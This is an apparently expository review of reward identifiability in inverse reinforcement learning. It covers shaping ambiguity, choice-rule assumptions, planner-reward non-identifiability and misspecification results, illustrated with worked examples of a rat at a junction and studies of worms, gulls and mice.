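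The data can also determine some predictions about new circumstances, even though the reward remains ambiguous. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015) worked out which ones in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For example, if the experimenter adds a treat known to be worth 1 for staying in B, both columns of the table give the same prediction of the new behaviour, because they still differ only by shaping. They give different predictions for the locked door because it changes the dynamics.

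The corollary is more useful to an engineer than to a biologist. Both columns produce the same ranking of policies but imply different answers about whether the agent likes leaving B. Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine step by step would also give different results for the two columns. To answer either question, the researcher has to restrict the reward or vary the environment.

### What a restriction buys

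Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting free parameters. With n states and k actions, a policy has n(k − 1) free parameters, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, while a state-action reward has nk. The reward therefore has n more, one for each state's value V(s), which the researcher can choose.

| | Free numbers | A and B | 10 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (observed) | n(k − 1) | 2 | 30 |
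| State-action reward | nk | 4 | 40 |
| State-only reward | n | 2 | 10 |

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour in a task that never ends, so a state-only reward has n − 1 numbers to determine. The larger example then has 30 observations and 9 unknowns. Most policies would fit no state-only reward, so the reward hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions could be refuted together. They become harder to refute if the researcher doesn't know the discount factor or the dynamics the agent plans with, because these add unknowns. For A and B there would be up to five more, one for the discount factor and four for transition probabilities.

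A count is only a guide, because some equations may repeat others. The exact condition for a state-only reward, which Cao and colleagues derive, is that one set of values V must explain the odds between every pair of actions in every state purely by where the actions lead. For A and B this means

α · ln(odds of switching in A) = g · (V(B) − V(A))

α · ln(odds of switching in B) = g · (V(A) − V(B)).

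The right-hand sides are equal and opposite, so the two odds must multiply to 1, which happens only if the two switching probabilities sum to 1. The agent with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 meets this condition, and being in B is then worth 1.54 more per step than being in A. An agent with 0.8 and 0.5 doesn't meet it, and changing α or g makes no difference because neither appears in the condition.

Relaxing the restriction even slightly removes the test. If the reward also includes a penalty for switching that is the same in both places, there are two unknowns for two observations, and the 0.8 and 0.5 fit perfectly with a penalty of −0.69, meaning that the agent enjoys switching. When no state-only reward exists, Cao and colleagues suggest instead choosing the V that makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. This always produces an answer, but it drops the state-only assumption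 that had just failed.

Economists often use anchors instead, one in each state. These supply the n missing numbers, which determine the rest of the reward. But they leave no surplus, so a model with anchors fits every policy as well as a model without them. The next table shows the results of applying two anchors and the state-only restriction to the original agent, with the state-only reward set to 0 in A.

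| Restriction | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B | Tries at the locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | over 99.9% |
| Switching is worth 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 67% |
| State-only | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 50% |

All three rewards reproduce the 80% and 20%, but only the state-only restriction could have failed to do so. Anchoring on staying suggests an agent that strongly likes moving to B and strongly dislikes moving back, while anchoring on switching suggests one that mildly prefers being in B. An anchor therefore needs support from outside the data. Rawat and Rust describe a fairly good anchor from Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction. A reader who abandons the story gets nothing further from it, so the reward for leaving is plausibly zero.

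Even a correct restriction on the reward may leave part of it undetermined. For example, an animal might always go from its nest to one of several feeding patches and return on the next step. Its choices may well exclude many state-only rewards. But adding 1 to the reward of the nest and subtracting 1/g from that of every patch, where g is the discount factor, changes neither the value of each round trip nor the choice between patches. An observer can therefore infer which patch the animal prefers, but not whether it prefers the nest to the patches.

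Other papers have a more modest aim. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly estimates one representative of the family of equivalent rewards, selected by least squares. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's strategy. When a single pair of strategies can't determine the responding player's exact reward, it looks for a reward that produces approximately the same responses.

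### Observing the agent in a second environment

A researcher who can change the environment needs fewer assumptions about the reward. Cao and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same reward across two environments, or two discount factors, whose effects differ enough. They proved that either no reward fits both of the agent's policies or the reward is determined up to a constant.

For example, suppose the agent now tries the locked door on 40% of its steps in A. The log odds are −0.41, which equals the difference in immediate reward between switching and staying. With the door open, this difference was ln 4 − 0.9 · (V(B) − V(A)). Setting the two equal gives V(B) − V(A) of about 2, which selects the right-hand column of the first table without any anchor.

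The two environments provide four observed rates, but the reward has only three numbers to determine besides the constant. The remaining rate is how often the agent leaves B while the door is locked. Leaving means being stuck in A for good, and the inferred reward predicts that the agent will do it roughly once in 10,000 steps. If the agent still leaves on 20% of steps, the reward and the auxiliary assumptions cannot all be true. The reward might be wrong, or the agent might not realise that the door locks behind it.

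*Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes* (Tang, 2009) reached a similar result for models with two actions. Such a model is not testable as it stands, even when the researcher knows the distribution of the unobserved influences on choice. It becomes testable, and its rewards identifiable, if the transitions vary for reasons outside the agent's control.

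A known deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. On its last step, an agent has no future rewards to weigh, so its choices directly show the differences in immediate reward. The agent with V = (0, 0) would still switch 80% of the time in A and 20% in B, whereas the one with V = (0, 2) would switch 40% in A and 60% in B. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which a deadline determines the reward up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state, its actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths, and the researcher must know what the final state is worth.

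This argument also requires the reward to stay the same over time. If it can change from step to step, the exact-fit formula applies again, with a separate V for each moment, and every sequence of policies has some sequence of rewards that fits it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this time-varying case and narrows the choice by looking for rewards that are sparse or low-rank. A researcher who thinks an animal's goals shift during an experiment needs a similar assumption about how they shift, because otherwise a change of goal could explain any change in behaviour.

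## The assumed link between reward and choice

The exact-fit formula assumes a choice rule, but nobody observes that rule any more directly than the reward. Assuming a different rule changes the reward inferred from the same choices. At the junction, the change can be large enough to reverse the inference about whether the food attracts or repels the rat.

### What counts as an error

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality or causal entropy maximisation. These assumptions lead to different explanations of why an animal doesn't always make the same choice in the same situation.

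An exactly optimal agent makes no errors, so if it takes two different actions in the same state, both must have the highest value. The rat visits both sites, so going near and going far must be equally good. Setting g = g⁴·f gives f = 1/0.9³ = 1.37. This calculation doesn't use the 80%. A rat that went near on 55% or 99% of trials would give the same estimate, because an optimal agent can split its choices between equally good options in any proportion.

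Under Boltzmann rationality, choosing a worse option is an error, and errors become exponentially rarer as the value lost increases. However, the action values come from the Bellman equation, which takes a maximum over later actions. The agent therefore plans as if it will make no errors later, even though it can make them at every choice.

Under causal entropy maximisation, the agent seeks variation, so it puts extra value on places where it will have several good options. Skalse and Abate motivate the rule with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several connections, because the faster route goes wrong if any connection fails.

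The two noisy rules agree at the plain junction if α = 1/b, but not if the far path involves a second choice. Suppose that after three steps the rat reaches a fork with an identical cup of food one step away on each side. For a Boltzmann-rational rat, the fork changes nothing, and f is still 0.95. An entropy-maximising rat gains α · ln 2 = 0.14 from having two equally good options, or 0.10 after discounting over three steps. The fork then accounts for part of the far path's value, so the same 80% gives f = 0.80. An entropy-maximising rat may also choose the worse option more often than the better one. If the far food is worth 1.3, going near earns slightly more reward (0.90 against 0.85). A Boltzmann-rational rat then goes near on 56% of trials, but an entropy-maximising rat does so on only 43%.

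### How noisy is the rat?

A researcher who settles on the Boltzmann rule still has to choose b. With g = 0.9 and the near food worth 1, the recorded 80% gives these results:

| Sensitivity b | Inferred reward at the far site |
|---|---|
| no noise (exact optimality) | f = 1.37 |
| 5 | f = 0.95 |
| 2 | f = 0.32 |
| 1.54 | f = 0 |
| 1 | f = −0.74 |

The sign changes because a rat that chooses more noisily would go to the far site more often by accident. At b = 1, a rat that found nothing of value there would still go on 29% of trials. This rat goes on only 20%, so the inferred reward at the far site must be negative.

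A researcher can set b to 1 without meaning to, because leaving b out of the Boltzmann rule has the same effect. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) leave it out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, as is common. The omission matters once the researcher also fixes the near food's reward at 1.

In every row of the table except the first, going near is worth more than going far. The difference is ln 4 / b, which is positive for any positive b. The data support a claim about which option the rat prefers, but not a claim that the far food is good or bad in itself, because that claim compares the food with getting nothing, which the rat was never offered.

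### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't avoid assuming a choice rule by inferring it together with the reward from behaviour alone. They call the choice rule a *planner*, which includes all of the agent's biases, false beliefs and short-sightedness. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with a policy if the planner, given that reward, produces that policy.

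In their setup, the observer already knows what the agent does in every state. Even so, every possible reward has a compatible planner, because one planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Watching the agent in a second environment can resolve some ambiguities, as it did with the locked door, but it need not resolve this one, because a planner that ignores the reward can also produce whatever the agent does at the locked door.

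Such planners look contrived, and a scientist would normally reject them in favour of a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. The argument runs as follows:

1. Given any compatible pair, one more short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
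2. Some degenerate pairs consist of little more than the policy. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which looks only at immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

The greedy pair is a close relative of the trivial reward.

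A second result is that reversing the sign of every reward, with a planner that undoes the reversal, keeps the policy the same and makes the program barely longer, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the original description. At the junction, b = 5 with foods worth 1 and 0.95 predicts 80% near choices, and so does b = −5 with foods worth −1 and −0.95. The second description is of a rat that dislikes both foods and usually picks the one it dislikes more.

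To show that a preference for simplicity would mislead an observer, one also has to show that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. Their evidence is about people. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include many such details. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so a "reasonable" pair contains information that the policy doesn't. These arguments are much weaker for a worm, whose true planner may be short. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture and applies to worms as well.

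The proofs also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair of planner and reward function has the shortest program. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't identify the correct pair, because the planner that ignores rewards runs as quickly as the policy.

### Evidence from inside the agent, and narrower planners

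People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't conclude that inferring rewards is hopeless. People must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that no observation of behaviour could supply.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help distinguish between possible rewards. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both can explain her call. If Alice were a computer program,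 anyone could read its code to see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

For an animal, the nearest equivalent to reading Alice's program is recording neural activity. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading the program helps only if a variable named as the chance of winning really represents that chance. Similarly, a neuroscientist who uses dopamine to choose between two planners needs a theory of what dopamine represents. That theory is another auxiliary assumption, although laboratories can test it in experiments unrelated to the junction.

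The other option is to consider fewer planners, and Shah and colleagues set out three possible restrictions. The first is that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, using a fairly simple planner. This is a strong assumption about people, who may have different biases in different tasks. It excludes many arbitrary planners, but not the one that minimises a reversed reward, since an agent can do that consistently everywhere. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the researcher knows its reward in some of the tasks. Each of these excludes the reversed reward. If a hungry rat nearly always chooses food over an empty dish, few biologists would accept that it is trying to avoid eating.

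In 2019, when most IRL methods assumed noisy optimality, Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn the planner instead. They simulated agents moving around a grid with rewarding and unpleasant locations, where each move had some chance of sending the agent sideways. Some agents had systematic biases, such as giving in to small rewards on the way to large ones or underestimating the risk of slipping. The researchers modelled the planner as a neural network with a built-in approximation to the Bellman equation. In one version, they trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then froze it and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the remaining tasks. In the other, they had no known rewards, so they fitted the network and the rewards together while keeping the network close to optimal planning.

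Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of learning, even when some of the rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong bias did better. That result is partly due to the neural networks of the time, but better networks wouldn't remove the need for the restrictions, which follows from the proof about reversed rewards.

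### Mistakes that carry information

Shah and colleagues show how assuming the wrong choice rule can mislead, using the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. A model that explains this behaviour as a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. Random noise doesn't explain the behaviour well either, because people underestimate how long tasks take much more often than they overestimate it.

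Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such errors matter. They used simulated agents because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so an inferred reward can't be checked against it. They created eight kinds of biased agent by altering parts of the Bellman equation. For example, one alteration replaced the maximum with a noisy choice, and others distorted the probabilities, rewards or discounting. The agents acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, making 64 possible reward functions. The researchers calculated the exact probability of each function given 3, 15 or 30 steps of observed behaviour.

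Treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming noise.

Rewards were often easier to infer from biased agents than from rational ones if the researchers modelled the bias correctly. For seven of the eight biases, at least one strength made 30 steps of behaviour more informative about the reward than 30 steps of perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a bias that weighted losses and gains differently. In a driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether they prefer high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake with one preference and stays in lane with the other. Rewards are likewise easier to infer from Boltzmann-rational agents than from optimal ones.

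Limiting the candidates to 64 reward functions removed most of the ambiguity that shaping causes, so these results isolate the effect of the choice rule. They also show why animals' irrationality is not by itself an objection to inferring rewards, since a bias harms the inference when the researcher has the wrong model of it.

### Which wrong rules are harmless?

Simulations can only cover the biases that someone thought to include. For each standard choice rule, Skalse and Abate instead worked out every other rule the agent could follow without invalidating the inferred reward. In their setup, the agent follows one choice rule, the researcher assumes another, and the data are unlimited. The researcher finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is *robust* to the error if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate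 define equivalence in two ways, as having the same optimal policies or as ranking all policies in the same order.

| Assumed rule | Recovers the optimal policies if the agent... | Recovers the full ranking if the agent... |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often (Theorem 56) | is Boltzmann-rational with a different b (Theorem 57) |
| Causal entropy | follows one of a set of rules with no simple description | maximises causal entropy with a different α (Theorem 59) |
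| Exact optimality | no wrong rule qualifies (Theorem 58) | no wrong rule qualifies (Theorem 58) |

These conditions are exact, so any wrong rule that doesn't fit a cell's description gives a wrong answer for some reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already ranked the three on this basis, finding Boltzmann rationality the most robust and exact optimality the least.

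An example with three options shows the gap between the two Boltzmann cells. Suppose a rat chooses between sites with action values of 1, 0.9 and 0. It goes to the best site 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, so it visits each of those 10% of the time. A researcher who assumes the Boltzmann rule with b = 5, and knows that the best site is worth 1, infers that each of the others is worth 1 − (ln 8)/5 ≈ 0.58. The researcher has found the best site, as Theorem 56 guarantees, but has missed that the second site is almost as good and the third is worthless. If an ethologist closed the best site and used the inferred reward to predict where the rat would go, they would expect an even split between the other two.

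Theorem 57 is consistent with the junction example, where changing b reversed the sign of f. The theorem guarantees only that the ranking of policies is preserved, and for every positive b, going near more often ranks higher. The sign of f affects how both options compare with staying at the junction, which the model doesn't include as an option.

The conditions are demanding because they require the right answer for every possible reward. A wrong rule that fails for some rewards might still work well for the rewards animals actually have. But real behaviour is unlikely to meet the conditions exactly. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard rules.

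### Small errors in the policy

Exact equivalence is a strict requirement, and a researcher might accept a slightly wrong choice rule if the inferred reward were then only slightly wrong. To study this, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. They prove that a choice rule is safe against small errors in the policy exactly when it turns very different rewards into clearly different policies (Theorem 71). No continuous choice rule does this (Theorem 72), and both noisy rules are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the reward never causes a jump in the policy.

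The proof uses rewards close to zero. Suppose two sites are equally far away, and going left is worth 0.001 more than going right. At b = 5, the rat goes left on 50.125% of trials. If the right site is better by the same amount, the rat goes left on 49.875%. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but telling either policy apart from an even split would take more than half a million trials. A slight bias to one side would reverse the conclusion.

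Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this limits what the theorem shows, since an animal is unlikely to have such a reward and an algorithm is unlikely to propose one. Theorem 84 shows that requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because one can add a large shaping term to a tiny reward, making its values large without affecting behaviour. The risk depends on how strongly the reward favours some policies over others. The rat at the original junction has a clear preference, so the risk there is small. If the true share of near choices were 79% instead of 80%, f would be 0.97 instead of 0.95. The theorem is more worrying for experiments in which an animal is close to indifferent.

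Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Their conclusion was more hopeful, though, because they found assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model reduces the worst-case error in the reward. They checked the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

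Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and Bhatia measure error and to what they assume. Hong and Bhatia use the Euclidean distance between rewards. By this measure, a tiny reward and its negative are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders. The measure also puts a reward far from a thousand times that reward, although both rank policies identically. The analysis assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which shaping usually prevents. Many of the results also require strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the fit gets worse at some minimum rate as the reward moves away from its best value. Hong and Bhatia leave open how often this holds.

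At the junction, where f is the only unknown, this last condition depends on how decisive the rat is. If the rat goes near 80% of the time, the fit worsens quickly as f moves away from 0.95. If it almost always goes near, the fit hardly changes over a wide range of f. Going near 99% of the time gives f = −0.03, while 99.9% gives f = −0.73, so an error of less than one percentage point in the policy can change the inferred value of the far food from nearly neutral to strongly unpleasant.

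## Which features may carry reward

After settling on a choice rule, a researcher still has to decide which features can carry reward. In the table for the junction, only food does. Running itself then doesn't reduce reward, so the rat's reluctance to go far can come only from the delay or from the food.

Suppose instead that each step costs the rat 0.1, on the scale where the near food is worth 1. The rat pays as it takes each step, so the first step's cost counts in full and discounting reduces the later ones. Going near is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Going far is worth

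0.656f − 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.656f − 0.344.

The recorded 80% still requires going near to be better by 0.277, so f = (0.8 + 0.344 − 0.277) / 0.656 = 1.32. The same data now imply that the far food is 32% better than the near food, rather than 5% worse. Each 0.01 of cost per step adds about 0.037 to f, so a cost of only 0.014 per step makes the two foods equal. Leaving travel out of the reward amounts to assuming that its cost is exactly zero, so it is a less cautious choice than it may look.

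The state description limits the reward further, because it determines which situations count as different states. If the state records only where the rat is, the reward, the policy and the dynamics can't depend on how hungry it is.

### A worm described by two numbers

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, tends to seek the temperature it was raised at if it was fed there. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised worms at 20°C, some with food and some without. They put 80 to 150 worms at a time on an agar plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. Each plate covered 14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C, so that a worm starting in the middle would have to move towards the warmer end, stay put or move towards the cooler end, respectively, to be at 20°C.

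The study described each worm's state by its temperature, T, and that temperature's rate of change, dT. It left out the worm's position on the plate because a worm has no way of knowing where it is. It included dT because earlier recordings had shown that a pair of sensory neurons called AFD respond to changes in temperature. Both reasons are good and come from outside the behavioural data. However, leaving out position meant that the analysis could not detect a preference for a particular location, such as the edge of the plate.

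A worm that is already moving in one direction will tend to carry on, whether or not it wants anything. The model therefore includes *passive dynamics*, the movement to expect from a worm that exerts no control. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that dT stays as it is and T changes by dT, each with some normally distributed noise. The worm can depart from this at a cost that grows with the size of the departure. Its best policy is then

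π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) · exp(v(s′)),

where P is the passive dynamics and v(s′) is the future reward, minus control costs, that the worm can expect from state s′. The reward follows from v:

r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ P(s′ | s) · exp(v(s′)).

The passive dynamics appear in both equations, so any regular movement that they fail to predict ends up in the value and possibly in the reward. If worms naturally drift into curves, for example, a model of straight passive movement would treat the curving as something the worms exert effort to do. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the mathematics allowed distributions other than the normal for the passive dynamics.

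The fitting procedure also needed a smoothness constraint, because the worms seldom visited some cells in the grid of possible T and dT values. The constraint penalised differences in value between neighbouring cells, on the grounds that animals act similarly in similar states. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers had designed the true function, smoothing reduced the error by 88.1%. That is good evidence for smoothing if the worms' real values resemble the designed ones. If a worm were indifferent at 22°C but strongly averse at 22.5°C, smoothing would make this change look more gradual than it is.

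### What fed and starved worms seemed to want

For the fed worms, the inferred value was highest at 20°C with no change in temperature (dT = 0). Below 20°C it was higher for warming, and above 20°C it was higher for cooling. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this pattern directed migration. Value was also high wherever dT was close to zero, not only at 20°C. They call this isothermal migration, in which the worm moves along a line of constant temperature.

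For the starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at surrounding temperatures, and the pattern of directed migration was missing, but the isothermal band remained. The researchers concluded that starved worms use only the temperature, not its rate of change (dT), to escape from their old temperature. This conclusion can only apply to how they escape, because staying at a constant temperature is itself a preference about dT.

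Starved worms probably still have the temperature information, so the claim is also about what they do with it. *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity* found that the AFD neurons respond to temperature similarly in fed and starved worms. Matsuyama and Mori (2020), in *Neural Coding of Thermal Preferences in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that feeding history alters the timing between AFD's response and that of the next neuron in the circuit. They describe starved worms as losing their attraction to the old temperature, which is a weaker effect than the avoidance that Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred. The distinction matters because a worm that is indifferent to 20°C has a different reward function from one that dislikes it.

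These patterns describe value and are easy to misread as rewards. A warming worm at 18°C will soon be at 19°C, while a cooling one will soon be at 17°C. Even if being at 20°C is the only thing a worm likes, the warming worm is better off. Directed migration can therefore appear in v even if r doesn't depend on dT. Yamaguchi and colleagues draw this distinction, taking the reward to represent the worm's preference and the value to represent its strategy, and they base their interpretation mainly on the value.

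### One dimension or two

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked whether dT belonged in the model by repeating the inference for fed worms with temperature as the only state variable. They compared the two models by cross-validation, fitting each to part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. The model with both temperature and dT predicted the worms' next states significantly better (p = 0.0002).

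This is evidence against the simpler description, and the result could have gone the other way. But the test removed dT from the whole state, not only from the reward. Without dT, the model also can't represent that a warming worm tends to go on warming, which would hurt its predictions even if no worm cared about dT. A test of whether the reward depends on dT would keep both variables in the state and compare a reward that can use both with one that can use only T.

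A second test has a similar limit. The researchers made 1,000 scrambled versions of the temperature records that preserved how each temperature depended on earlier ones, and applied the same method to them. Both migration patterns were stronger in the real data than chance would explain (p < 0.001 for each). This rules out random wandering as an explanation, but the test doesn't compare the two-variable description with any other description of a worm that has a preference.

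The junction example shows how a comparison of models can go wrong when none of them includes the right feature. Suppose the researcher moves the far site and records the rat's choices at each distance. One model has a food-only reward with f = 0.95, and the other adds a travel penalty of 0.1 per step with f = 1.32. The rat actually doesn't mind running, but it dislikes the exposed entrance to the far path, which lowers its reward by 0.2 each time, and the far food is worth 1.25.

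| Steps to the far site | Food only | Food and travel cost | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% near | 40% near | 60% near |
| 3 | 74% | 63% | 72% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 88% | 94% | 90% |

Both models fit perfectly at four steps, but the food-only model fits much better at the other distances. A researcher who compared only these two models would reasonably prefer the food-only one and report that the rat values the far food slightly less than the near food, when it actually values the far food 25% more. The remaining errors, such as 66% against 60%, are a sign that something is missing from the model, but they don't show that the missing feature is the entrance.

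### How much of the past the worm's state should include

Yamaguchi and colleagues did not give their model the worm's earlier temperature history. Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo (2021), in *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, provide indirect evidence on whether this matters. They built a computer model of the neurons involved in steering and ran 200 searches for settings that would make model worms migrate as real ones do. Eight models fitted well. In all eight, the curvature of the worm's path depended on temperature changes that persisted as it moved forward, not on the tiny oscillations it senses as its head swings from side to side every 4.2 seconds. The model AFD neuron responded to a weighted history of the previous 100 seconds.

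Another simulation by Ikeda and colleagues, however, points towards a state with only the current rate of change being sufficient. They replaced the neurons with a table that gave the curvature for each temperature and direction of travel, and chose left or right at random. The model worms still migrated towards warmth. On an even gradient, direction determines dT for a worm moving at a steady speed, so T and dT were together enough to produce this steering. The study thus supports including a rate of change, provided it is smoothed over more than a head swing. Ikeda and colleagues did not infer any rewards or compare state descriptions.

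Slower changes are harder to dismiss. The AFD neurons respond only above a threshold temperature, and *A repressive regulatory cascade shapes temporal patterning of activity-regulated gene expression* describes how this threshold rises over minutes and hours after a worm moves somewhere warmer. According to *The AFD-expressed SRTX-1 GPCR does not contribute to AFD thermosensory functions*, the worm's preferred temperature takes about three to four hours to reset. An hour on the plate is therefore probably too short for the preference to change completely, but long enough for the AFD threshold to change. The model assigns a worm at 23°C the same state after five minutes as after fifty.

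### What a gull can be found to like

The worm study tested one alternative description, but studies of wild animals often have to use whatever maps exist. For *Trajectories Prediction of the Black-Tailed Gull Using the Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Takemura, Suzuki and colleagues attached GPS loggers to gulls breeding on Kabushima Island in Japan to learn what determines their routes over land. These gulls catch anchovies at sea, eat insects in paddy fields and take waste from fish markets.

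Their features came from a public map that assigns every 100-metre square to one of 12 land uses. For each land use, they made one map showing which squares had it and three showing how close each square was to the nearest example. The closeness score fell with distance at a different, arbitrarily chosen rate in each of the three. This gave 48 features, and the reward for a square was a weighted sum of them.

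The gulls favoured "sea" and "other land", a leftover category that includes ports, artificial land and athletics stadiums. If the fish markets are in the ports, a taste for fish waste would appear as a taste for all "other land", including stadiums. Takemura and colleagues recognise this and call the lack of finer maps their biggest problem. They also suspect that flights over the sea influenced the weights too much for a study of flights over land. The method also could not have discovered that the gulls were following the wind or other gulls, because all 48 features described land use.

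The researchers' coding of the maps adds another assumption. On the basic maps, a square scores 0 if it has the land use and −1 if it doesn't. All the weights they plot are positive, and every square lacks at least 11 of the 12 land uses, so crossing any square gives negative reward and shorter routes are better by default. This penalty is much like the travel cost at the junction, except that it comes from the choice of 0 and −1 as scores.

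Hirakawa and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they used IRL to fill gaps in seabird tracks. Seabirds may take a roundabout route between two points, but models whose state is only a position on a map tend to produce direct routes (Ogawa, Tamaki and colleagues, 2019, *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories*). Hirakawa and colleagues therefore added time to the state. A bird that has an hour to get somewhere ten minutes away can then take a detour without the model having to assign a higher reward to the detour itself.

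Ogawa and colleagues compared the descriptions with and without time on ten test flights, measuring how far each reconstructed track was from the real one. The average error was 5.8 without time and 5.3 with it, compared with 12.2 for a straight line. The difference between the two models is small, given that errors varied by about 3 from flight to flight. Updating the feature weights once took about 15 seconds without time and more than six hours with it, so the team went back to the description without time.

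They also found that the grid itself created a preference for diagonal moves. A bird in their model can move to any of eight neighbouring squares, and a diagonal step covers more ground than a horizontal or vertical one but earns the same reward. They tried to correct this by dividing the reward by the length of the step. The preference does little harm when the aim is to fill gaps, but a biologist would be wrong to attribute it to the bird.

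### When a missing variable turns into a reward

The detours are an example of a general trade-off. If the state leaves out a variable that affects behaviour, the reward has to account for that variable's effects. Suppose a rat is at a dish that sometimes runs empty and refills a little later. When the dish is full, the rat stays for another step 90% of the time. When it is empty, the rat leaves 90% of the time. The dish is empty on three quarters of the steps the rat spends there.

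A researcher who records only the rat's location sees it leave on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of steps. With the logistic rule and b = 5, leaving must be worth ln(0.7/0.3) / 5 = 0.17 more than staying. The inferred reward implies that the rat would rather be away from the place where it eats. If the researcher then provides a dish that never runs empty, this reward still predicts that the rat will leave on 70% of steps, but it should leave on only about 10%, as it does at any full dish.

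The same thing can happen with real animals. In one widely used maze experiment, mice could collect water at most once every 90 seconds (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*). *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) explains their trips away from the water by a "tired" intention with its own reward function.

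Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred one reward function for fed worms and another for starved ones. They could have described the same behaviour with a single function of temperature (T), its rate of change (dT) and hunger. Both descriptions assign the same rewards to fed and starved worms, but only the single function can also apply to a worm that gradually gets hungry, and only if the researcher specifies how reward depends on intermediate levels of hunger.

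Sheng and colleagues simulated a case where the missing variable was known. Their agent headed for one corner of a five-by-five grid, and a hidden counter recorded how often it ran into a barrier. Each encounter made it 15 percentage points more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner, up to a maximum of 90%. They fitted two reward functions, along with a small neural network that used a running summary of the past to estimate which one was in force. This predicted new runs better than any other method they tested. The next-best method treated switching as dependent only on the agent's current goal. It predicted behaviour almost as well, but its estimate of the reward after the agent gave up was less accurate. Even in a simulation with only one missing variable, then, a good fit did not reliably indicate an accurate reward.

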